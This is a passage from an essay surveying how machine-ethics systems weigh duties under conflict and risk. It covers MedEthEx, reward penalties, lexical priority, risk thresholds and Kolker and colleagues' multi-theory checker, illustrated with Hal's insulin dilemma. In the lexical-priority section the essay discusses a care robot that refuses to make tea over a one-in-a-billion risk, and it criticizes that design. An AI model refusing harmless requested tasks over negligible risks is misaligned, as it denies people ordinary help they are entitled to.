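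Anderson and Anderson also reply that ethicists do agree on many questions that people once disputed, such as slavery. They think that scoring a contested case would show whether ethicists disagree about which duties are involved or about how strong those duties are. This is an advantage, because two doctors who disagree about a patient's refusal could compare their scores and find that they differ only about whether the patient's fear is irrational, which they can investigate.

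Another objection is that the score for violating someone's autonomy would have to depend on how many people profit from the violation. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, because this will please the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to rule the plan out. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the manager's autonomy should matter more when there are more shareholders.

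This is a strong objection to adding up scores, but the Andersons' program, MedEthEx, doesn't do that. Under its first condition, a big enough difference in autonomy decides the case whatever the other two scores are, so nobody would have to raise the manager's score to match the shareholders' gains. But MedEthEx learned this condition from cases in which patients made decisions about their own bodies, and ethicists would have to supply cases about companies and employees before a program could learn a similar condition for the manager.

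Hooker and Kim also dispute one of the Andersons' scores. In a case from EthEl's area of work, a patient declines a medicine that would only make them more comfortable, and the Andersons treat notifying the supervisor as a violation of autonomy. On Hooker and Kim's account, a person violates someone's autonomy only by interfering with that person's plans of action, and wanting the supervisor not to find out is not a plan. Notification could be a violation if it led to the patient losing privileges they were going to use, unless they had agreed to this arrangement on admission. No learning method can settle this dispute, because the program receives the autonomy score as an input.

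### Degrees of compliance

The scores described so far have three to five levels, but other designers use a continuous scale. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The system converts facts about a case into degrees, applies rules written by experts to work out the level of ethical risk, and then chooses an action to suit that level. An expert might write "if the harm is high and the patient's understanding is low, the risk is high". A small change in the facts then does not necessarily turn "permitted" into "forbidden".

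A degree of this kind measures how fully a duty was met, and is easy to confuse with a probability. If a friend arrives ten minutes late for a lunch appointment, a designer might say that the friend kept the promise to degree 0.8, which does not mean there was an 80 per cent chance that the friend kept it. The numbers from OpenAI's grader also ran from 0 to 1, but those were probabilities, which can be high even when the fault is trivial.

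Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, give each norm i a number φᵢ. It is zero or more if the machine satisfies the norm, and below zero if the machine violates it, with larger negative numbers for worse violations. They combine the numbers in two ways, using a weight αᵢ for each norm's importance:

Γ = Σ αᵢφᵢ

Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

Γ adds up all the weighted scores, while Ψ adds up only the violations. Suppose a delivery robot scores +5 for safety and −2 for privacy, with both weights equal to 1. Γ is +3, which looks satisfactory because the robot's safety outweighs its intrusion on someone's privacy. Ψ is 2, and would stay at 2 however safe the robot became. Ψ is the better measure for prohibitions, since driving carefully doesn't make it permissible to read a customer's letters. However, it still allows one violation to be traded for another, so a serious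 breach of privacy can score the same as several small lapses in safety.

Batzorig and colleagues use Ψ to correct a machine's actions. If the machine intends to do u₀, the correction chooses the action u with the smallest value of

(u − u₀)² + ηΨ(u)

where η is the strength of the correction. They describe this as departing from the original action only as far as is necessary to make it acceptable. That is true only if η is large enough. Take a car that intends to drive at 60 miles per hour where the limit is 50, with φ equal to 50 minus its speed. If η is 20, the formula gives exactly 50. If η is 10, it gives 55, and the corrected car still breaks the speed limit.

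### Duties as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer can encode a duty as a penalty in the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using pairs of simple learning programs that played repeated games against each other. Their norm-based player lost points whenever it defected against a partner who had cooperated on the previous move.

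To see the effect, suppose two players who both cooperate get 3 points each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Without a penalty, defecting always earns one more point in the current round. Now add a penalty of 3. If the partner cooperated last time, the rewards are:

| | Partner cooperates now | Partner defects now |
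|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 points whatever the partner does. A penalty of half a point would not have been enough, because defecting would still have been better by half a point. If the partner *defected* last time, no penalty applies and defecting is again worth one point more. The encoded duty therefore protects only people who have just cooperated. It does not require anyone to resume cooperating with a partner who defected, even by mistake.

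In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), the same three researchers applied this kind of reward to a small language model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and compared it with a utilitarian reward based on both players' points. They found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some of the strategies also carried over to other games of the same type, which is encouraging because a duty that worked in only one game would be of little use. But all the games give the model a short list of moves and a clear record of what the partner did, and a care robot would have neither when deciding whether Hal's neighbour has "cooperated".

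The size of the penalty still needs a justification. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, calculate it instead of guessing. They keep the reward for the task apart from the ethical reward, which includes penalties for breaking norms and credit for praiseworthy acts. They then look for a weight w that makes an ethical policy the best one under the combined value

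V = V_task + w × V_ethical

In their example, an agent finds rubbish in its path and learns to take it to a bin instead of throwing it aside. Suppose carrying the rubbish to the bin has a task value of 14 and no ethical penalty, while throwing it at a passer-by has a task value of 20 and an ethical value of −10. If w is the weight on the ethical value, the agent chooses the bin when 14 > 20 − 10w, so w must be more than 0.6. Suppose the agent could also drop the rubbish in a hedge, with a task value of 17 and an ethical value of −2. For the agent to still choose the bin, w must be more than 1.5.

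The minor offence needs the larger weight because the agent gains more from it for each point of wrongdoing. The weight therefore measures how tempting the violations are, not how much the duty matters. If the agent's errand became twice as valuable, the designer would have to recalculate the weight, even though littering would be no worse. The method works well for a designer who has already decided that the duty must always take priority, but it cannot help someone decide when a duty should be overridden.

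### Ranked classes of value

Lexical priority, which Kolker and colleagues' program uses for its utility classes, offers a middle course between a filter and a single total. For instance, a designer could put threats to life in the first class and damage to property in the second. Suppose a robot has three ways to get Hal some insulin:

| Option | Life | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Break down Carla's front door | −1 | −8 |
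| Use the spare key without asking | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for the delivery | −4 | 0 |

The first two options tie on life, so the robot compares them on property and uses the key. Waiting is ruled out at the first comparison because it scores worse on life. Unlike a filter, this method gives an answer when every option breaks some duty, and it distinguishes minor damage from major damage. The designer doesn't have to decide how many broken doors equal a life, but still needs a defensible scale within each class.

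Lower classes matter only when the higher ones tie, and with finely graded scores exact ties are rare. If the key took slightly longer than breaking the door and so scored −1.01 for life, the robot would break the door. An obvious repair is to ignore small differences, but this can make the preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the program ignores any difference of less than 1 in the first class:

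| Option | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 0 |
| B | 9.4 | 1 |
| C | 8.8 | 2 |

B beats A because their first scores are close enough to count as equal, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because their first scores differ by 1.2, so no option is best. Rounding the scores to whole numbers before comparing them prevents this cycle, but then 9.4 and 9.6 count as different while 8.6 and 9.4 count as equal.

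The patients who refuse treatment are harder for this approach, because no ranking of the three duties gives the right answers. If autonomy comes first, the doctor always accepts the refusal, even from the patient who wrongly believes the cancer has gone. If non-maleficence or beneficence comes first, the doctor keeps pressing the patient whose religion forbids the antibiotic. The ethicists put autonomy first only when the refusal is fully autonomous, and a ranking of whole duties cannot express this condition.

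### Is weighing faithful to Ross?

A program can score duties without contradicting Ross's view that they have no general ranking, because the scores can change with the facts of each case. In an example from the Andersons, someone has promised to clean out their elderly parents' overflowing gutters today. Just before they leave, a friend whose car has broken down rings to ask for a lift and reminds them that they owe her a favour. Keeping the promise might be more pressing if a storm is coming, and helping the friend might be if she is stranded on a dangerous road. The program can therefore give fidelity, the duty to keep promises, more weight than helping the friend in the first case and less in the second.

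Fixed weights are harder to reconcile with Ross. They give fidelity and gratitude the same relative importance in every situation, and he gave no reason to expect that. Learned conditions like MedEthEx's are more flexible, since they let the importance of one duty depend on another, but they are limited to one type of dilemma. MedEthEx's principle is for doctors whose patients refuse treatment, and Anderson and colleagues expect other fields to need other duties and principles. Svegliato and colleagues' approach, which sets a tolerance for the total of penalties, is further from Ross than MedEthEx's.

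A program that works from scores must give the same verdict on any two cases with the same scores. Ross could accept this if the scores captured everything relevant, because two cases that call for different answers must differ in some way. GenEth relies on the same idea when it prompts for a new duty or a wider scale. But if ethicists can add a duty every time the principle gets a case wrong, no case can count against the principle, which may become little more than a list of past answers. Testing it on many new cases without changing the scores would show whether it has, and 40 per cent of 28 questions is a small start on that testing.

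The Andersons also claim Ross's support for the *content* of what MedEthEx learned, but the connection is weaker than it looks. Under the learned principle, a slight harm is enough to justify challenging a refusal that is not fully autonomous, but a slight loss of benefit is not. The Andersons link this to Ross's view that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence. For Ross, though, non-maleficence is the duty not to injure others, and a doctor who accepts a refusal injures nobody but fails to prevent harm from the illness. The Andersons cover this case by including *allowing* harm in the comparison, but on Ross's list, protecting someone from a disease looks more like beneficence. The learned principle shows that ethicists care more about preventing harm than about providing extra benefits, which is plausible but is a different claim from Ross's.

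Ross also thought that people could form only a considered opinion about which duty is weightier. MedEthEx gives definite verdicts, but only as advice. The health worker decides whether to follow it, and can consider things the scores leave out, such as how the patient sounded when refusing. Anderson and colleagues chose this advisory role partly because they expected the public to accept it more easily, and they see it as a step towards machines that follow ethical principles themselves. Such a machine would have to act on the scores alone, which would leave no place for Ross's final act of judgement.

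## Duties when outcomes are uncertain

Suppose Hal is 97 per cent sure that Carla told him years ago that he could take her insulin in an emergency. Whether taking it is theft depends on whether she did. A true-or-false flag for "this act is theft" cannot record his uncertainty, but a program could store a 3 per cent probability that the act is theft. The designer would then have to decide how the checker should treat a duty that an act might break.

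### Three rules for risk

Write p(a) for the probability that act a breaks the duty. A designer can choose between three main rules:

- Forbid any chance of a violation: reject a if p(a) > 0.
- Forbid chances above a threshold t: reject a if p(a) > t.
- Minimise expected violations: choose the act with the smallest E(a) = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …, where outcome i has probability pᵢ and contains nᵢ violations.

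The any-chance rule forbids Hal from taking the insulin, but a threshold of 5 per cent permits it. Minimising expected violations requires him to wait, because waiting involves no thefts and taking the insulin involves 0.03 on average. This rule always chooses an option with no risk of a violation if there is one. To let benefits count, the designer has to add something, such as the tolerance in Svegliato and colleagues' prima facie version or an exchange rate between violations and benefits.

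For a ban on breaking the law, Kolker and colleagues write the any-chance rule as

(P₁ > 0 ∧ w₁) ∨ (P₂ > 0 ∧ w₂) ∨ …

where Pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and wᵢ is true if that outcome involves breaking the law. The formula checks only whether each probability is above zero, so a chance of one in a billion gives the same result as certainty. Svegliato and colleagues' divine command version is equally strict.

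A rule that forbids any act with a nonzero chance of violating a duty would forbid almost everything. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) points out that nearly any act has some chance of breaking a promise that the agent has forgotten. A program avoids this problem only because its model gives some violations zero probability, often because the designer left a possibility out. Adding a one-in-a-million outcome to make the model more realistic can therefore turn a permitted act into a forbidden one. Forbidding only acts that are certain to violate a duty is no better, because hardly anything is certain and the duty would almost never apply.

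### The insulin case

In the original case, Carla has not agreed, so taking the insulin is certainly theft. All three rules then require Hal to wait, however dangerous waiting is.

Kolker and colleagues contrast an any-chance ban with a utilitarian calculation in which each death counts as −10. For taking the insulin, the expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5

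If Hal waits, he dies in the first hour with probability 0.6 and in the second with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the expected value is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Waiting an hour and then taking the insulin if he is still alive has an expected value of 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. On this calculation, he should take the insulin at once.

Now replace the ban on theft with a ban on causing death. The results depend on which deaths the designer attributes to Hal:

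| Deaths that count as violations | Taking the insulin | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Any death that follows | 0.4 chance of a violation, 0.5 expected deaths | 0.84 chance of a violation, 0.84 expected deaths |
| Only Carla's death for lack of the insulin Hal took | 0.25 chance of a violation, 0.25 expected deaths | No violation |

If every death counts, the any-chance rule forbids both options. This assumes that Hal can cause a death by failing to act and that the duty protects Hal as well as other people. If the designer rejects either assumption, waiting breaks no duty and the rule forbids only taking the insulin. Minimising expected violations favours taking the insulin in the first row but waiting in the second.

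Counting every death is crude, because it attributes Hal's death to the theft when Carla's insulin turns out not to be enough. A more careful designer might say that Hal causes a death only if the person would have lived had he chosen differently. The program would then need the probability that Hal would die under both options, which can't be determined from the probabilities given in the case.

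Lee-Stronach (2018), in the philosophy thesis *Morality Under Risk*, notes a drawback of treating doing nothing as always permissible, though it might seem safer. When every positive action carries some risk of wrongdoing, the agent would always have to do nothing.

If omissions do count, a fixed limit on risk can exclude every option. A 5 per cent limit on causing death excludes both of Hal's options, although a death is about twice as likely if he waits. Lee-Stronach imagines someone forced to play Russian roulette on another person with either five or six bullets in a six-shot revolver. Five bullets are better because the victim has some chance of survival, but a rule based on each act's risk in isolation forbids both options and so cannot identify the better one. Lee-Stronach proves that every rule of this type that forbids some acts not certain to be wrong faces such cases.

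The solution is to compare the options and forbid all but the least wrongful. Lee-Stronach thinks even Kant can be read this way, since Kant held that the stronger of two conflicting grounds of obligation prevails. But "permitted" then means only that nothing less wrongful was available. Someone who fires the gun with five bullets may still have a duty to compensate the victim, and a program that stores only "permitted" would not record this duty.

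### The argument against thresholds

If a threshold is used, someone has to choose the number. Kolker and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that allowing more risk when the benefits are greater, though tempting, could turn the duty into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a problem using the example of a skier who is endangering several people's lives. A bystander can save them by killing the skier, but does not know whether the skier is threatening them on purpose. Suppose there is an absolute duty not to kill anyone who poses a threat innocently, and that the bystander may kill the skier if the chance that the skier is innocent is no more than 5 per cent.

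Now suppose there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening a different group. Each has a 3 per cent chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. The threshold permits the bystander to shoot the first skier, and it permits shooting the second. The chance of killing at least one innocent person by shooting both is

1 − 0.97² = 0.0591

or 5.91 per cent, so the threshold forbids doing both. Jackson and Smith find this kind of dilemma especially implausible, and reject thresholds because of it.

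Two acts that are harmless separately can be disastrous together. Huemer gives the example of a bomb disposal expert who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will set it off by cutting both. Cutting the blue wire is acceptable only if she leaves the red one alone. The skiers are different, because shooting one has no effect on the other or on the people in danger. A threshold violates Huemer's principle that if each of two acts is right *whether or not* the agent does the other, then doing both is right.

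A checker's verdict can therefore depend on how a programmer divides up the machine's behaviour. It may approve each of a hospital robot's injections separately but reject the same injections submitted as one action called "treat the ward". If each act has a 3 per cent risk of violating a duty, 23 acts are more likely than not to include a violation, provided the risks are independent, as with graders' mistakes. If the two skiers were friends who were either both innocent or both guilty, the combined risk would still be 3 per cent and the conflict would disappear.

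### Do the replies work?

Patrick Hawley, whose 2008 reply Lee-Stronach discusses, would also apply the limit to combinations of acts. The bystander rules out any course of action that exceeds the limit, then chooses the best of the rest, which means shooting one skier but not both. This is consistent, but the people on the second slope die because the bystander has already used up the permitted risk on the first.

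Lee-Stronach objects that the method can leave no permissible option. A doctor must treat thirty patients, each with a 90 per cent chance of doing well on drug A and a 10 per cent chance of being harmed by it. Drug B has the opposite chances. Giving everyone drug A will harm at least one patient with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, and giving anyone drug B makes harm even more likely. If the probability of harming at least one patient may not exceed 95 per cent, every way of prescribing the drugs is forbidden, although drug A is the better choice for each patient.

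The problem is worse for institutions. Suppose a court system is under an absolute ban on punishing the innocent, again with a 5 per cent limit. Even if it convicts only when the chance of innocence is 0.005 per cent, the chance that it has punished an innocent person exceeds the limit after 1,026 convictions. Huemer asks whose convictions should count towards the total. If everyone's count, courts will need stronger and stronger evidence as convictions accumulate. If each juror counts only their own, the evidence needed to convict a defendant will depend on which juries those jurors have sat on before. A company with thousands of identical care robots would face the same choice. A shared risk limit would soon stop all the robots, while separate limits would make a patient's treatment depend on which robot came.

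In their 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, which Lee-Stronach also discusses, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argue that the duty is owed to individuals, so the threshold limits the risk to each person. On this view, the bystander may shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 3 per cent risk of wrongful death and the pair has no separate right of its own. This is a good answer to the original case, and it also allows courts to function. A designer could adopt it by storing a risk for each person affected instead of one for the act.

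But the conflict returns when several acts endanger the same person. In one of Lee-Stronach's examples, a patient has three life-threatening conditions, each needing a different drug. If each drug has an independent 3 per cent chance of harming the patient, each treatment is within the limit, but the risk from all three together is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7 per cent.

Huemer gives a more damaging counterexample, which applies to a rule that limits the risk of killing any innocent person to 10 per cent. A soldier in a just war can end it in one of two ways, either of which would save far more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. The rule forbids shooting the brother but permits destroying a city, because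 each resident has only a one in ten chance of being in the chosen city. It therefore permits certainly killing a million innocent people while forbidding possibly killing one. A designer could add a limit on the total number of expected deaths, but a limit on totals can again permit two acts separately and forbid them together.

Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that absolutists can answer their critics with standard expected utility theory. That theory normally lets enough small benefits outweigh any harm, but Lee-Stronach explains in *Morality, Uncertainty* how to prevent this by capping the total value of the benefits. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as −100, and the value of curing headaches rises with every headache cured, approaching but never reaching 5. No number of cures can then justify a certain killing. A chance p of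 killing someone counts as −100p, so enough cures can justify a risk below 5 per cent, but no number can justify a risk of 5 per cent or more. This threshold follows from the values assigned to the outcomes, so it doesn't have to be added as a separate rule.

The difficulty with repeated acts remains. Suppose two acts each carry a 3 per cent risk of killing an innocent person and each would cure headaches worth 4 points. Each act alone gains 4 − 3 = 1 point. Together, their expected harm is 6 points and their benefits are worth less than 5, so doing both is wrong. A program that assesses each act separately will approve both, while one that keeps a running total will approve the first and reject the second. Lee-Stronach acknowledges in the thesis that the proposal needs a principled account of whether to assess single acts or sequences. Without one, the proposal does not solve Jackson and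 Smith's problem.

Huemer would give up absolute duties. If certainly breaking a duty has a finite weight W, a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. With W at 100 and no upper bound on benefits, the two acts gain 8 points and lose 6, so both are permissible, separately or together, and the grouping of acts no longer matters. But enough cured headaches could then justify killing someone, which absolutists deny. For designers who want a duty to be absolute, none of the replies works in every case. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's comes closest when the risks are small and fall on different people.

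### Tiny probabilities under lexical priority

Ranked classes of value seem to keep a duty strict without requiring a threshold, but when outcomes are uncertain, they let even a tiny risk in a higher class override any benefit in a lower one. The program compares the options' expected values class by class, starting with the highest. Suppose a care robot ranks life above comfort and could make Hal a cup of tea, with a one in a billion chance of fatally scalding him. If death counts as −10, making the tea has an expected value of −0.00000001 in the first class, and not making it has a value of 0. The robot therefore refuses, and it would still refuse if a thousand guests wanted tea.

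This happens because the program compares only which expected value is higher, not by how much. Since exact ties are rare, comfort will hardly ever affect the decision. Lesser goods have the same problem when another good is lexically superior to them. Huemer imagines a donor who ranks artistic masterpieces above any improvement to lives that are barely worth living. Paying almost anyone to paint has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so this ranking implies that the donor should give everything to art and nothing to the poor.

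Replacing the ranked classes with an infinite penalty would make things worse. A 0.1 per cent chance and a 99 per cent chance of an infinite loss both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the program would treat a slight risk and a near certainty as equally bad.

Lee-Stronach defends lexical priority by allowing agents to ignore sufficiently unlikely possibilities. In one example, an official who puts public safety above passenger satisfaction is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. The danger is that pedestrians will be careless:

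| | Chance of carelessness | Safety value if careless | Expected safety value | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.001 | −1,000 | −1 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 0.45 | −2 | −0.9 | −1 |

Keeping the limit scores 0.1 higher on expected safety, so satisfaction never counts. Lee-Stronach suggests ignoring any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely alternative, for example when the odds are below 1 to 99. If the official raises the limit, the odds of carelessness are 1 to 999, so the official ignores that possibility. Raising the limit then has an expected safety value of 0 and becomes the better option. The cut-off would vary with the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available. The best cut-off gives the best expected results when people follow it as a general rule.

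This would let the robot make tea, but the official's decision is harder to accept. All the danger of raising the limit comes from the possibility the official ignores. If the safety values stand for deaths, the official has chosen more expected deaths to please passengers. Lee-Stronach could reply that such high stakes call for a lower cut-off, but a machine that works out the stakes to set the cut-off has already done most of the calculation the cut-off was supposed to avoid.

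The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. A 2 per cent risk of a fatal accident has odds of 1 to 49, so it stays in the calculation. If the designer splits it equally between four streets, each street has a 0.5 per cent risk against a 98 per cent chance of no accident, or odds of 1 to 196, and the calculation leaves out all four risks. Lee-Stronach accepts that the moral theory has to specify which possibilities to distinguish. Someone concerned about fairness might separate the risks to different groups, while someone worried about a nuclear disaster might consider only the total risk.

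In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach also defends the strict ranking, while admitting that under it the slightest chance of doing right takes priority over any certainty of doing good. Lee-Stronach argues that doing good has value only if the agent acts rightly. Someone who tortures a child to make everybody else happy cannot claim credit for their happiness. This argument is persuasive when the wrongdoing is certain, but it is hard to extend to the cup of tea. In all but one case in a billion, the robot wrongs nobody, so nothing cancels the value of the tea. Bounded values handle this case better, because they allow a small comfort to outweigh a sufficiently tiny risk.

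### Breaking a duty and being to blame

All the rules above use the probabilities available when the agent decides, so they cannot establish whether the act actually broke the duty. Huemer illustrates the difference with Chris, who is working late and walks down the hall to the toilet, unaware that a hungry bear is in the building. There is a reason for Chris to stay in his office, but he could not have acted on it.

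Hal's uncertain memory of Carla's permission produces four possibilities:

| | Carla had agreed | Carla had not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Hal had good evidence that she had | No theft and no blame | Theft, but little or no blame |
| Hal had poor evidence that she had | No theft, but some blame for taking the risk | Theft and blame |

Kolker and colleagues judge a decision by what the agent knew at the time. They follow Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, a procedure for assessing choices from the viewpoint of their possible outcomes. They distinguish a flawed decision from one the agent merely regrets, since people often regret results they could not have foreseen.

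A program needs to store both the probability of a violation before the act and whether a violation occurred. If a developer tests a checker on past cases labeled only by how they turned out, the test will penalize it for approving careful decisions that ended badly and reward it for approving reckless ones that ended well. But the actual result still matters. If Hal took Carla's insulin in the mistaken belief that she had given permission, he should replace it even if his mistake was reasonable.

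Blame also depends on what the agent could have found out, and Hal could have phoned Carla. Under a 5 per cent threshold, his 3 per cent doubt is already low enough, so the rule gives him no reason to call. Minimising expected violations gives him no reason either, because he can avoid any risk of theft by waiting. A rule that weighs the risk of theft against the danger to his life can give him a reason to call, provided that he would leave the insulin alone if he learned that Carla had never agreed. The philosopher Holly Smith has argued that deontologists cannot explain why people ought to gather information before acting. Lee-Stronach replies that they can if they use decision theory to put a value on the information. If a robot is 97 per cent sure of Carla's consent only because its designer never considered that she might have changed her mind, the designer is to blame.

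## One checker for several theories

A hospital, its regulator and its patients may each approve a different ethical theory for the same care robot. One theory might use a true-or-false ban on theft, and another an expected number of deaths. Rautenbach and Keet's Genet files let a machine switch between theories but follow only one at a time. Kolker and colleagues designed a checker that runs several theories together and returns a single verdict, without first converting their values to one scale.

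### What each theory has to supply

For every kind of morally relevant information, which Kolker and colleagues call a *moral consideration*, the designer specifies five things. Their 2025 paper does this for act utilitarianism and for an absolute ban on breaking the law:

| Part | Act utilitarianism | Ban on breaking the law |
|---|---|---|
| Type of value | A number | True or false |
| Judgement of each transition | −10 for each death | True if this step breaks the law |
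| Way of combining values with probabilities | Average weighted by probability | True if any possible outcome is true |
| Preference order | Higher is better | False is better than true |
| Consistency test | The two numbers are almost equal | The two values are the same |

A transition is a step from one situation to another, such as Hal waiting an hour and surviving. The planning software recalculates the values in rounds and uses the consistency test to determine when to stop.

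Because each consideration has its own operations, the program never adds a true-or-false value to a number of deaths. This is an advantage over a single duty score, but the results still depend on which operations the designer chooses. For example, the ban's any-chance rule treats a plan with a small risk of theft the same as one with a large risk.

In this design, a moral theory consists of one or more considerations and a rule for using them to criticise a decision. Stakeholders can rank the theories, or rank them equally if they are unsure which is right.

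### Looking back from each outcome

The criticism follows Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, which means looking back at a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it chooses the research and fails, the decision was still sound, because the chance was worth taking. If it makes the beauty product, it can see in hindsight that it passed up a good chance to save lives.

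To turn this into a procedure, Kolker and colleagues (2023) have the program create an argument for every outcome of every action. The argument claims that choosing the action was acceptable even though it led to this outcome. The program then compares the outcome with each outcome of the other actions, and asks two critical questions for each theory:

1. Did this outcome violate the theory when the other outcome did not?
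2. Was the chosen action also more likely to violate the theory than the other action?

If the answer to both questions is yes, the other outcome *attacks* the argument. For a utilitarian theory, the questions are whether the other outcome had greater utility and whether the other action had greater expected utility. To calculate an action's acceptability, the program adds up the probabilities of its outcomes that face no attack. It then chooses the most acceptable action.

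With only one utilitarian theory and one scale of utility, the procedure always selects the action with the highest expected utility. No alternative can attack that action, because the answer to the second question is always no. Any action with a lower expected utility has at least one outcome open to attack. With a single ban and no other theory, the procedure selects the action least likely to break the ban. The procedure affects the decision when theories disagree, but in these single-theory cases it only provides a way to explain the decision.

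### The library's recommendation

Kolker and colleagues tried this on their automated library, which must decide whether to use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student with a test the next day. If the library recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6. The student passes with probability 0.7 after using the book and 0.3 otherwise. The chance of passing after a recommendation is therefore

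0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

compared with 0.30 if the library ignores the book. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out about the recommendation.

If passing is all that matters, recommending is fully acceptable. Ignoring has an acceptability of 0.3, because an attack succeeds whenever the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. Kolker and colleagues give this probability as 0.3 in one place, but correctly as 0.7 later.

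Now let a pass be worth 1 point and let discovery cost h points. Recommending has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.05h, which falls below 0.30 when h is more than 4.8. Kolker and colleagues tried values on both sides of that point:

| Cost of discovery | Recommend | Ignore | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |

They then returned to the version in which only passing has utility and added a duty not to misuse personal data. Recommending the book always breaks this duty and ignoring it never does, so every argument for recommending faces an attack, and recommending has an acceptability of 0. The utilitarian attack on ignoring still succeeds when the student fails, so ignoring has an acceptability of 0.3. The library therefore ignores the book, although the low score means this choice is also open to criticism.

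The algorithm printed in the paper would not produce that 0.3. When two outcomes attack each other under different theories, it records neither attack. Ignoring would then have an acceptability of 1. The verdict would be the same, but the sign of a dilemma would disappear.

A more serious weakness is that acceptability reflects how often something bad happens but not how bad it is. Suppose the book contained instructions for an antidote, and the student would die instead of failing. With the same probabilities, the scores would still be 0 and 0.3, and the library would protect the borrowing records even though this made the student much less likely to survive. If the student were certain to die without the book, both options would score 0 and the program would have to break a tie. Ignoring severity lets Kolker and colleagues avoid saying how many exam passes equal a breach of privacy, but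 it also means that their method treats a death and a failed exam alike.

### An absolute ban that permits theft

The 2025 paper applies the procedure to whole plans, using a longer version of Hal's dilemma. His delivery is 200 minutes away, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each ten-minute step without insulin. On the way to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being arrested and forced to wait. Once there, he must search for the insulin, and he can leave money for it. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each step without insulin.

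Kolker and colleagues used separate theories for Hal's welfare and Carla's, an absolute ban on stealing, and a milder ban that allows stealing with compensation. They report *non-acceptability*, so lower scores are better:

| Theories | Chosen plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal ranked above Carla | Steal | 0 |
| Carla ranked above Hal | Wait | 0 |
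| Hal, Carla and the absolute ban, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal, Carla and the milder ban | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

With the absolute ban in force, the program still recommends that Hal steal. The ban raises the score for stealing from 0.109 to 0.237. The difference is the probability that Hal gets as far as stealing, which requires him to survive the walk, avoid arrest and survive the search (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.128). Waiting scores almost 1, because Hal almost certainly dies and so nearly every outcome violates the theory that protects him.

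The ban stops being absolute when the program combines it with the other theories. A single possible theft marks the whole plan as a violation, as an absolute ban requires, but this only determines the answer to the second critical question. The program then multiplies each successful attack by the probability of the outcome and adds the result to the attacks from Hal's and Carla's theories, so the ban counts the same as any other theory.

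The plan to steal gets a good (low) score partly because Hal usually dies before he can carry it out. If he were certain to reach the insulin, the ban alone would add 1 to the score and Carla's likely death would add about 0.85. Waiting can score no more than 1, so the program would choose waiting even though stealing would save him. In the simpler two-hour case, with one utilitarian theory and the ban at equal rank, the same method also selects waiting. Taking the insulin at once is certain theft and scores 1, while waiting scores 0.84, the probability that he dies.

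Kolker and colleagues suggest that the original 0.109 comes from outcomes where Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. Their own rule excludes this, because no other plan gives Hal better prospects. Carla's death is a better explanation. If she goes without insulin for the 18 steps that remain after the theft, the probability that Hal steals it and she dies is

0.128 × (1 − 0.9¹⁸) ≈ 0.109

The milder ban's score fits the same pattern. The larger payment has a 0.3 probability of not covering the cost of the insulin, which adds 0.128 × 0.3 ≈ 0.038 to the 0.109 and gives 0.147. Their table ranks Carla's theory below Hal's in that run, but this is probably a misprint, since Hal's theory would then have blocked the 0.109.

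A designer who wants the ban to be absolute has to rank it first, because the stored value alone does not make it absolute. Lower-ranked theories then cannot attack a plan that the ban ranks higher, so waiting scores 0 and Hal waits. Ranking the ban first also lets even the smallest chance of theft override any benefit, as with the robot that refuses to make tea.

Adding a practical goal can leave the ban with no effect. In two further runs, the goal was for Hal to get insulin, every step had a cost, and the program considered only plans within a budget that had some chance of reaching the goal. It again chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0 even when the ban was included. Setting this goal had already excluded waiting, the only lawful option. The ban probably had no effect because every plan for getting insulin in time involves some chance of theft, so the ban gives all these plans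 the same value and cannot attack any of them.

### Counting theories or counting arguments

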